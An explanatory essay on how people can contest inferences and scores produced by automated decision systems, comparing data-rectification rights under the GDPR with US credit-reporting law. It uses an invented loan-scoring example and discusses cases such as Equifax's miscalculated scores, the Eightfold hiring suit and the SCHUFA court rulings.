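# Contesting inferences rather than data in AI decisions about people

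## How does challenging an inference differ from correcting data?

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to judge people they know mainly through records. A model takes in recorded facts about a person (the input data) and produces a conclusion about her (an inference), such as that she is probably under 18, has a one-in-three chance of repaying a loan, or would suit a job. An inference expressed as a number is a score. The decision is the action somebody then takes based on the inference, such as refusing the loan.

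Data protection law gives people some control over recorded facts about them. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, grants a right to "the rectification of inaccurate personal data". Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, illustrates the right in *What can I do if I find that personal data … is incorrect?* with a wrongly recorded birth date or address, which is easy to disprove and correct. But an organisation that holds a third party's opinion of someone has no duty to change it just because that person disagrees. It can add the person's statement of disagreement to the file.

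A model's inference falls between fact and opinion. Organisations store it like a fact, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes many such outputs as a "statistically informed guess" about what may be true of a person now or later (*What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, 2023). Someone can accept every fact behind the guess and still object to it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of a job applicant who agrees that her employment history is accurate but disputes an employer's reading of it as a sign of poor integrity. Because the history is already accurate, a right to correct it does not help her challenge that reading.

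### An invented loan application

The following case is invented, and so is its formula. A lender scores applicants on their income, the share of their credit limit that they use, and how often they have recently moved home. Counting moves is less odd than it looks: Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a German consumer advice centre, lists changes of residence among the known ingredients of the score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (a company that collects data on borrowers and sells reports and scores to lenders). The lender's model first adds the facts up:

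z = −1 + 0.05 × income in thousand euros − 1.5 × share of credit limit used − 0.5 × recent moves

It then converts the sum into a chance of repayment between 0 and 1:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A higher z means a higher chance of repaying, and z = 0 gives 0.5, the lender's minimum for approval. The applicant earns 40,000 euros, uses 40% of her limit and has two recent moves on file. So z = −1 + 2 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.6, which gives her a chance of about 0.35, and the lender refuses her.

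Suppose first that she has not moved and both recorded moves belong to a namesake. Correcting the count to zero raises z to 0.4 and the chance to about 0.60, so she gets the loan.

Suppose instead that she did move twice, because her employer transferred her. Every input is then true, so there is no data to correct, but the conclusion may still be wrong about her. The model's penalty for moving reflects everyone in the lender's past data who moved, including people who left because they could not pay the rent. Her transfers may have little bearing on whether she repays, since her employer kept paying her salary. If her moves carried no extra risk, her chance would again be about 0.60. Nobody has established that they carry none, so she and the lender would have to argue about whether they do.

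| Situation | Income (thousand €) | Moves counted | z | Chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File as it stands | 40 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.35 | Refusal |
| One move was the namesake's | 40 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.48 | Refusal |
| Both moves were the namesake's | 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Approval |
| Both moves real, higher income | 52 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | Approval |

As the one-move row shows, a justified correction can leave the decision where it was.

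### Where errors enter

Errors in input data include out-of-date employment status, duplicate entries in a credit history, and public records that concern another person of the same name (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*). Errors can also arise when data is prepared for analysis. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reproduced an earlier study of a German bank's loan applications and found that the study had miscoded age and a duration variable, though neither error changed the conclusions. How much an error matters depends on how the data is used. One wrong address in training data, the past cases from which a model learns its weights, barely affects the result, as the ICO notes in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, but the same mistake in data used to act on a customer can do real damage.

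A model can learn the wrong thing from accurate records. Mukundan and colleagues cite the use of health spending to measure health need, which understates the needs of patients who have worse access to care. They also cite arrest records, which reflect where the police look as well as who offends. Other errors come from what the designers left out. The invented lender counts moves but ignores the reasons for them, so it penalizes evictions and job transfers equally. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) describes a comparable problem in German care allowances, where a form rates a person's independence in daily activities on a four-point scale and may misjudge applicants whose needs vary. A model that was sound when built can also become outdated. The ICO gives the example of a system that scores CVs for a job whose required skills change every two years.

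The 0.35 describes people who share the applicant's three recorded values. Applying it to her is an inference, and saying what it means about her is another. Mukundan and colleagues separate these inferences using a hiring model that predicts how long employees stay. An employer may apply the general pattern to one applicant, read a low forecast as a lack of diligence, and reject her. The forecast could be accurate without anyone having measured diligence, since people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers.

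The lender has to choose the 0.5 cut-off, because no amount of data can determine it. A lender willing to accept a 0.35 chance of repayment would have approved the same applicant on the same score. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this choice as ethical because it sets how many mistakes of each kind the lender will tolerate. Even if the hypothetical model were perfectly calibrated, about 35 of every 100 applicants with a 0.35 chance would have repaid, and the lender would reject all of them. Policy also sets such defaults outside lending. For example, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company applies more protective settings in its chatbot ChatGPT when it is unsure whether a user is an adult.

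A person can contest a decision even when the forecast behind it is well founded, because the forecast may still be a poor reason for that decision. The lender might have offered a smaller loan. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an employer who can support only a forecast of retention has to explain why retention is a relevant and permissible ground for rejecting anyone.

### Present facts, future acts and evaluations

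How a person might show that an inference is wrong depends on what kind of claim it makes.

Some inferences, such as ChatGPT's estimate of a user's age, concern a present fact that can be checked. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system considers signals such as general conversation topics and the times of day when a person uses the service, and it can place an account under teenage protections even if the user has already given an adult's date of birth. An adult misjudged in this way can't fix the error by correcting her date of birth, which was already right. She can instead disprove the inference by sending a live selfie or an identity document to an outside verification company, which confirms her age. The drawback, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, is that misjudged adults must hand over more personal details to undo a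 guess they never asked for.

Checkable mistakes like these are common. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), users rated 48.8% of an AI system's inferences about them as completely accurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. The paper also cites research in which major data brokers averaged 24.4% accuracy on inferences involving gender and age bracket.

When a lender forecasts that an applicant will default, there is no fact to compare the forecast with, because default is a future act, so the applicant cannot prove it inaccurate. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) call this the verifiability problem in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*. If the lender then refuses the loan, nobody can ever find out whether the forecast was right. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender, which cover 53,367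 issued loans and 337,277 rejected applications. Nobody can observe whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and likewise observed repayment only among those.

Waiting for the outcome would not fully settle the matter, because one outcome can't refute a probability. If the hypothetical applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid, the lender could reply that about a third of people with her score do. A challenge to a forecast therefore has to dispute the facts used, the omission of other facts, or how well the general pattern fits this person.

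Evaluations, such as a judgement that someone is suitable for a job, are harder still. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) summarises a lawsuit against Eightfold, an AI hiring platform, over assessments that allegedly label applicants "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads the application. No document or later event can conclusively settle whether someone is a team player. Testing the model may not help much either. The ICO warns that where the target is subjective, high accuracy may mean only that the system reproduces the average opinion of the people who labelled its data. Häuselmann and Custers find a similar difficulty with inferred emotions, because only the person can verify what she felt, but her word does not count as objective evidence.

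Real scores often mix forecasts with judgments. According to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), the Eightfold complaint also alleges that the company gives applicants a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5. The score appears to be a forecast, but it depends on someone's judgment about what success in the job means.

### Rectification, explanation, recourse and contestation

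People who receive a bad decision can ask for several different things, and the two versions of the loan case call for different ones.

Rectification is the legal right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. It fits the namesake version exactly, provided the lender then reruns the application. Whether the right also covers the score is disputed. Häuselmann and Custers argue that it does, because a score about a person is also personal data. But they add that the applicant would need objectively verifiable evidence for the score she wants instead, and no such evidence exists for a forecast.

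The applicant with the job transfers might try another part of Article 16, which lets people complete incomplete data by adding a statement. She could have the lender note that her employer ordered both moves. But the formula has no term for the reason behind a move, so it would still return 0.35. Häuselmann and Custers say it is unclear what, if anything, an organisation must do with such a statement. It can affect the decision only if someone reads it and has the power to depart from the score.

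An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes this from contestation, which addresses whether the decision was correct. Both versions of the applicant need an explanation, and the kind they get matters a great deal. If the lender tells the woman who never moved that she has too many recent moves, she will spot the mistake at once. The lender could instead tell her that an income 12,000 euros higher would have brought approval. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which different inputs would have changed the output. It would be true, but it wouldn't reveal the mix-up with her namesake.

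Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is wrong in the bank's records. A counterfactual explanation reveals the error only if it happens to mention that ratio. They think it is simpler and more reliable for the bank to check its records with her.

Recourse means changing one's own circumstances so that a later decision comes out differently. Researchers can compute which changes would suffice; here, either earning 52,000 euros or paying off all her card debt would bring the applicant to exactly 0.5. Recourse is the wrong remedy for the woman with a namesake, since she would be working to offset somebody else's moves. It might well get the transferred employee a loan next year, but it would treat this year's refusal as sound. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, which presumes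 that the decision was right, from contestation, which starts from the possibility that it was wrong.

Contestation is arguing that a past decision or inference was wrong and asking someone to review or reverse it. Lenders may worry that helping people do this also helps them cheat. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) distinguishes gaming a system from both correcting its errors and improving one's qualifications, and counts only gaming as harmful to decision quality. An applicant who concealed real moves would be gaming the system, but one who discloses them and explains the reason gives the lender more true information than it had.

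In the namesake version, contestation and rectification work together, because the corrected record is the ground for reversing the decision. In the transfer version, contestation is the only one of the four that addresses her complaint. She can offer overruling evidence, which is a fact the model did not use and that would reverse the decision if the lender considered it. Freiesleben and colleagues, who rank grounds for contesting by strength, give the similar example of a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts and notes. Huang and Grote give a closer example from medicine. A model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan man, since vegan diets tend to be low in iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The model is accurate in general and his diet is correctly recorded, but the reasoning behind the prediction does not hold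 for him.

Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. A letter from the employer confirming both transfers would plausibly be enough to start a review. Overturning the decision would take more evidence, because someone has to judge how much a transferred employee's risk differs from that of other people who move. A lender that has recorded only the number of moves may have no figures on that either.

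## What can people dispute about a credit score in the United States?

Two federal laws govern most of what an American can do about a credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers credit bureaus and the companies that use their reports. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. Under these laws, a rejected applicant can see her records, learn her score and the main factors that lowered it, and get false records removed. Neither law requires anyone to reconsider a score that is based on accurate records.

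### How a dispute proceeds

The invented applicant's file contains a namesake's two moves. If the lender got them from a credit bureau, she starts by telling the bureau which items are wrong. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the bureau must investigate for free and finish within 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends relevant information during the first 30. The bureau can drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, including one with too little information to investigate, but it must tell her why.

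Within five business days the bureau must also send the dispute, with all the relevant information she supplied, to the company that provided the item, usually a lender or a debt collector. Most of these messages go through e-OSCAR, an online system the bureaus share. The bureau picks a code from a standard list, such as "not his/hers", and can attach a short text and copies of her documents. The supplier checks the message against its own records and replies that the item should stay, be changed or be deleted. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, reported that the bureaus forwarded about 85% of disputed items to their suppliers and settled the rest themselves.

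The codes work for complaints about ownership, balances and payment dates. They don't help the applicant in the version where her employer did transfer her twice, because the bureau has recorded her moves correctly.

If the item turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau must delete or change it. The rule on unverifiable items favours the consumer, since it applies even when the supplier has simply lost its records. The bureau can restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate.

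The bureau then has five business days to send the applicant the result and a revised report. If she asks, it must also notify lenders who received the old report in the past six months and employers who received it in the past two years. But the Act doesn't require any of them to reconsider their decisions, so she would have to reapply or persuade the lender to review her application again.

If the bureau sides with its supplier, she can add a statement to her file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports containing the disputed item must include the statement or a summary, but the statement won't change a score from a formula that only counts moves.

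### Why the score falls outside the procedure

Credit bureaus must investigate disputes about "any item of information contained in a consumer's file", but a score is usually not in the file. Bureaus store records and run a scoring model on them when a lender asks. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, they do not have to keep scores.

The same part of the Code limits what people can see. A consumer may ask for all the information in her file, but the bureau can leave out "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". Congress created a separate right to one kind of score in 2003. On request, and for a reasonable fee, a bureau must supply:

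- her current or most recent credit score, its date and the range of possible scores;
- the key factors that lowered it, up to four, in order of their effect (the number of recent credit enquiries can come on top);
- the name of whoever provided the score.

When a consumer asks a credit bureau for her score, the bureau must also tell her that her lender may use a different one. The right to see a score doesn't cover mortgage ratings that consider factors besides credit information, such as the size of the down payment, because the legal definition of "credit score" excludes them.

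This provision does little for a consumer who disputes the score itself. Many lenders use scores from FICO, a company that designs the models and lets the bureaus run them. A bureau that only distributes another company's score need not explain it further or process a dispute about it. The bureau must give the consumer the developer's name and contact details, but the Act does not set out what the developer must then do for her.

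This exemption does not cover a bureau that develops scores or modifies someone else's. But such a bureau could argue that a score calculated on demand was never an item in the consumer's file, so it is doubtful that the consumer has a right to an investigation even from that bureau.

### The reasons a lender must give

A lender that refuses credit has to send an adverse action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must either state the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that a lender with enough information to decide may not give an incomplete application as its reason.

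Under the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act, a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and the CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". Even the shorter version would give the woman with the namesake something to check, but the transferred employee would learn only that the lender had counted something true.

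Lenders can choose how to pick the reasons. The interpretation describes two acceptable methods and allows others with substantially similar results. Both methods compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick out the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. The table applies both methods to the invented loan formula, using invented averages.

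| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of limit used | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| Recent moves | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Her main problem is moving when she is compared with applicants who barely passed, but income when she is compared with everyone. With three factors, only the order changes, but when a model has dozens of factors and only four reasons can be listed, the choice of comparison can determine whether a factor appears at all. The same problem arises with complex models, which lenders often explain with attribution methods such as SHAP. These methods divide the difference between the applicant's output and a reference output among the inputs, and somebody has to choose the reference. Improving a listed factor would also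 not necessarily have brought approval.

A lender's reasons for its decision are also distinct from the key factors behind a bureau's score. The CFPB pointed out in Circular 2023-03 that passing on the key factors does not by itself satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's requirement to give specific reasons.

That circular was the second of two on complex algorithms. The first, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with lenders whose models were too opaque for them to identify their own reasons. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), it said lenders may not use a complex algorithm if they then can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. The 2023 circular added that lenders can't simply choose the closest reason on the government's sample form. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what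 she bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars, along with many other guidance documents it had issued since 2011, in a notice that took effect on 12 May, and both appear in its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The duty they interpreted survives. The National Consumer Law Center's guide for lawyers (NCLC, 2025) notes that the withdrawal changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation, and that the CFPB did not criticise the reasoning of any particular document. A court could still find that reasoning persuasive. But borrowers have lost a regulator that is keen to act on that reasoning, since the CFPB said it was reducing enforcement and would not prioritise the withdrawn guidance.

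The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes changes to disparate impact liability (for unintended but unjustified harm to a protected group), special credit programmes and small-business lending deadlines. It mentions no change to the duty to give reasons. Disparate impact claims matter here because they challenge the model's general pattern, which an applicant with accurate records can't do by disputing their file.

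In 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining banks' use of AI. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the advocacy group Better Markets objected that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons.

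### How common errors are, and how disputes end

The best evidence on errors in credit records is fairly old. For a December 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recruited 1,001 consumers and had researchers review 2,968 reports from the three national bureaus with them. Participants disputed the errors that might affect their scores. FICO then rescored the reports so the FTC could see whether corrections changed the scores.

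| Outcome | Share of the 1,001 participants |
|---|---|
| Found a potentially material error in at least one report | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Saw a score change as a result | 13% |
| Saw a score change by more than 25 points | about 5% |

About four in five of those who disputed an error got some change. That rate may overstate how well disputes work for most consumers, who don't have a researcher to help them spot material errors, as these people did. A change also doesn't always show that the record was false, because a bureau sometimes deletes an item when its supplier fails to verify it.

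The error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Consumer Reports asked nearly 6,000 volunteers to check their reports in 2021, 34% found at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes were in personal details such as names and addresses, and only 11% of volunteers found mistakes in account information. People who suspect a problem may also be more likely to volunteer, so the FTC's figures are the better guide to the population.

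In 2015, the FTC followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. Thirty-seven now accepted that the information was right, while 84 still thought that at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. The follow-up shows that consumers often remain unpersuaded after a dispute closes, but it did not establish who was right, so it can't be used to estimate how many true errors survive a dispute.

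The CFPB received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, nearly twice as many as the year before, and roughly 85% of them concerned credit or consumer reporting. These counts don't measure how often reports are wrong, because one person can file several complaints, and the credit bureaus accuse credit repair firms of filing in bulk.

All these figures concern the records used to calculate scores. The FTC treated a FICO score recalculated from corrected records as the right score and did not examine whether it described the person well. The FTC would therefore have counted someone with an accurate file but a misleading score as a consumer without errors.

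### What courts treat as inaccurate

People who lose a dispute can sue. The *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, in the FTC's edition, requires a bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". To win, a consumer generally has to show that the report was inaccurate, and courts have disagreed for years about whether a mistake on a legal question counts as an inaccuracy.

In *Denan v. Trans Union* (2020), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that credit bureaus did not have to decide whether the borrowers' loans were legally valid. On this view, bureaus check facts and leave legal questions about debts to the courts. This distinction is hard to apply because whether somebody owes a debt usually depends on both facts and law.

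Other appeals courts have moved to a different test, which is whether somebody can readily check the alleged error. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), a borrower argued that bankruptcy had wiped out his student loan. The court in New York ruled against him because the answer depended on an unsettled legal question, so the alleged error was not "objectively and readily verifiable". Later that year, the same court made clear in *Sessa v. Trans Union* that there is no blanket exemption for legal disputes. In *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations* (2024) and *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (2025), courts applied similar tests to the companies that supply the records.

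This helps people with a simple legal complaint, such as that a court has clearly cancelled their debt. It does little for the transferred employee, because neither she nor the bureau can easily verify a forecast.

People can dispute some inferences. When Sandra Cortez tried to buy a car in 2005, the dealer's credit report from TransUnion carried an alert that she might be on a government list of people barred from doing business in the United States. TransUnion's software had matched her name to that of a woman who had a different middle name and was born 27 years later. Her birth date was enough to refute this inference about her identity. TransUnion argued that the alert was not part of her file because another company stored the data. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), an appeals court in Philadelphia held that the duties to disclose and reinvestigate did apply to the alert.

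### Equifax's miscalculated scores

A score can also be wrong because of a purely technical error. Between 17 March and 6 April 2022, a coding fault on an older server at Equifax, one of the three national bureaus, corrupted some of the values used to calculate credit scores, such as the age of a person's oldest account. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had their score shift by 25 points or more, and that their credit reports did not change.

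So an affected borrower could have requested her file and found every item correct. If she had disputed an item, its supplier would have confirmed it. Finding the fault required running the calculation again with working code, which she could not do and had no clear right to demand.

Most people learned of the error from press reports that August, months after lenders had used the scores. Borrowers quickly sued in federal court in Georgia. One of them, Nydia Jenkins, alleged that her score had been off by about 130 points and that she had lost a pre-approved car loan because of it.

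In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty. Most of the order concerned Equifax's handling of ordinary disputes, including ignoring consumers' documents and letting deleted errors return, but it also covered the flawed code and the inaccurate scores. The order ended the CFPB's case but did not decide the borrowers' claims.

The episode shows that American law can treat a score as wrong, at least when it differs from what the model should have produced. Equifax would not have broken any rule if it had applied the formula correctly and the score had still been wrong about a borrower's risk.

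### One rent record, different rights

The right to dispute even a recorded fact depends on where the lender got it. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that a borrower's rights after a refusal depend on how the lender obtained her rental history.

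The rules for lenders come shortly after the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes*. Suppose a landlord wrongly recorded three late payments and a lender refused a loan because of them.

| Where the lender got the record | What it must disclose under the Fair Credit Reporting Act | Can the applicant demand a reinvestigation? |
|---|---|---|
| A credit bureau's report | The bureau's name and contact details, any credit score used and its key factors, and her rights to a free report and to dispute it | Yes, by the bureau |
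| The landlord, or another outsider that is not a bureau | Her right to ask for the reasons; then, on written request within 60 days, the nature of the information | No |
| A company under common ownership with the lender | That she can ask; then, on written request within 60 days, the nature of the information | No |

The late payments are false in all three cases, and in each the lender also owes her specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But a reason such as "rental history" only helps if she can get the record checked. If the record came straight from the landlord, she has to persuade the landlord or the lender to look again, and neither has to meet a 30-day deadline or delete items that can't be verified.

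A lender can therefore reduce its applicants' rights, even unintentionally, by changing its supplier. The effect depends largely on whether the new supplier is legally a consumer reporting agency, the Act's term for credit bureaus and similar companies.

### Are Eightfold's scores consumer reports?

The definition of a consumer report is also at issue in a 2026 suit over Eightfold's "likelihood of success" scores for job applicants. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed the suit in a California state court in January. They allege that Eightfold compiles information about applicants and sells assessments of them to employers, and they argue that this makes it a consumer reporting agency and its assessments consumer reports. Eightfold has denied gathering data from social media and says it uses what candidates choose to share or its customers provide.

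The wording of the Act gives the plaintiffs a serious argument. It defines a consumer report as any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or creditworthiness, among other things, and that someone uses or expects to use in deciding on credit, insurance or a job. That definition is not limited to recorded facts. An agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers, for a fee, to supply reports to others. Eightfold's best answer is probably that it supplies software with which employers evaluate their own applicants. The CFPB took a view closer to the plaintiffs' in a 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring, but it also withdrew that circular in May 2025.

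If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would have to get an applicant's permission before obtaining the assessment and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She might then see her score for the first time while she still had a chance of getting the job, and she could correct the facts behind it, such as a missing qualification.

It is much less clear that she could get the score itself changed. Eightfold could argue that a likelihood of success is one of the "predictors" that an agency may leave out of its file disclosures. She could reply that an agency must delete whatever it cannot verify, and nobody can verify that she is a 2 out of 5. Taken literally, that rule would threaten almost every evaluation an agency keeps on file, so courts would probably read it narrowly. And if she sued over accuracy, courts that require something objectively and readily verifiable could reject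 her claim because the score cannot be verified.

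## What must European credit bureaus explain, and who reviews the result?

An American can ask a credit bureau for her score and the main factors that lowered it. In Europe, Article 15 of the GDPR instead entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them. Article 22 restricts these decisions. Credit bureaus long argued that they did not make them, because they only calculate a score and the lender decides what to do with it.

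### The 2023 SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's highest court rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. A woman in Germany had been unable to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret.

The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the law firm Loschelder (2023), this means the GDPR in principle prohibits scoring that banks treat as decisive. It allows exceptions, for example where a national law permits the scoring and protects the people concerned.

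The court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain the score, and the lender usually doesn't know the logic behind it. The bureau knows the logic but would owe her no explanation.

The ruling left applicants with a problem of proof, because they can't see how a bank uses a score. SCHUFA welcomed the ruling and said it already advised its customers not to base binding decisions on the score alone. A bank that followed this advice, or merely claimed to, could weaken its applicants' right to an explanation from SCHUFA.

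### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic of its assessment. The bureau challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to say no more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not explain how the bureau arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the bureau gave CK no further information. When she asked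 the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the bureau had already met its obligation.

The explanation also seemed to contradict the refusal. The information CK received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the bureau's actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford ten euros a month. CK challenged the city's answer before the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what CK would need to understand and check the explanation. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled her to that information, and the Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025.

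| Information | The Vienna expert's list | The Court of Justice's answer |
|---|---|---|
| CK's own data | All data used for each factor | She must be able to understand which data the bureau used, and can check them under her general right of access |
| The formula | Yes | Not enough by itself, and the bureau need not always disclose the full algorithm |
| The value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value | Yes | No fixed list; saying how far different data would have changed the result may be enough |
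| Scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers | Yes, so that she could check for consistency | If these contain other people's data, an authority or court decides what she may see |

The Court held that a bureau must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so a general account of how it scores people is not enough. If the assessment behind CK's refusal differed from the one the bureau had sent her, the bureau also had to explain the difference. It could not avoid explaining by saying that its calculations were too complex.

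The Court objected to a bare formula because the GDPR requires explanations to be concise and intelligible. The invented lender's formula describes the calculation completely, but many applicants would not know how to interpret 1 / (1 + e^−z). A detailed description of every step also fails this requirement. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

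A drawback of this approach is that an applicant can't recalculate her score from a short statement in plain language. She could do so with the formula if she or a friend had some mathematical training. The Court did not stop bureaus from supplying both, but it did not require them to.

A bureau that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that a state may not decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

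The procedure lets an independent reviewer compare the explanation with the actual calculation without revealing the calculation to competitors. But the applicant may still have to argue about a model that only the judge and the bureau have seen.

### What claimants in Germany must show

Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about SCHUFA's explanations on 21 October 2026. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), SCHUFA had already sent the claimants their stored data and tables of the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. The tables included the estimated probability that each person would pay and the risk associated with each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at these figures. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ruled at least partly in their favour in October 2025, and SCHUFA appealed.

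SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the court in Dresden must hear the cases again, but the written reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that if the score really decided whether a company would deal with a person, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against one another. The judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim that this would reveal a protected algorithm. SCHUFA could presumably still argue that a particular detail is secret, but the judges would then have to weigh that claim against the applicant's interests.

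A claimant therefore has to connect a particular score with a particular decision. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the test is whether the company relied decisively on the score it received when deciding about the contract. Someone outside the bank could hardly prove this directly, and the federal judges named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, explains that if SCHUFA transmits a score and a refusal follows immediately, courts presume that the score caused the refusal. SCHUFA would then have to rebut the presumption. Its letters help claimants because they give the date of each transmission. If an applicant's score went to the bank on Monday and she received a refusal on Tuesday, she could show most of what she needs with the SCHUFA letter and the bank's refusal.

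She also has to word her request precisely. According to Rijo, the claimants must rewrite two parts of their request because the court found them too vague. That requirement is awkward for people who are asking because they don't know how the scoring works.

The judges doubted whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score". SCHUFA calculates this score only for consumers themselves, so no lender acts on it. Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) had reasoned similarly in *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), holding that a score has no adverse effect on a person if no third party learns of it. The reasoning is coherent, but it has the odd result that SCHUFA may not have to explain to consumers the one score it produces for them.

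Hubrig praises the presumption but objects that people must now suffer a concrete disadvantage, such as losing a loan or a flat, before they can examine the calculation. In Hubrig's view, this reduces a right to control information about oneself to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

The GDPR's wording gives the judges some support. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least in those cases" where an automated decision exists, though "at least" leaves room to require it in other cases. In a judgment of 11 June 2026, published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also made the right to this information depend on an automated decision, but accepted a score that played a decisive role in somebody else's decision as sufficient.

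The restriction matters most to people who plan ahead. An American can ask for the key factors in her credit score months before she applies for a mortgage. Under the German judgments, a person who has not yet been refused anything can see her data, but she has no right under the GDPR to learn in detail how SCHUFA weighs it.

### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA has been replacing the scores at issue in these cases since March 2026. In slides on SCHUFA's transparency efforts, Blasek (2025) counted more than 250 criteria behind six scores for different industries, some of them hard to explain. The new score has twelve criteria, including payment defaults and recent credit enquiries. Each criterion earns points, which add up to a score between 100 and 999. A person who knows her points can therefore recompute the score herself.

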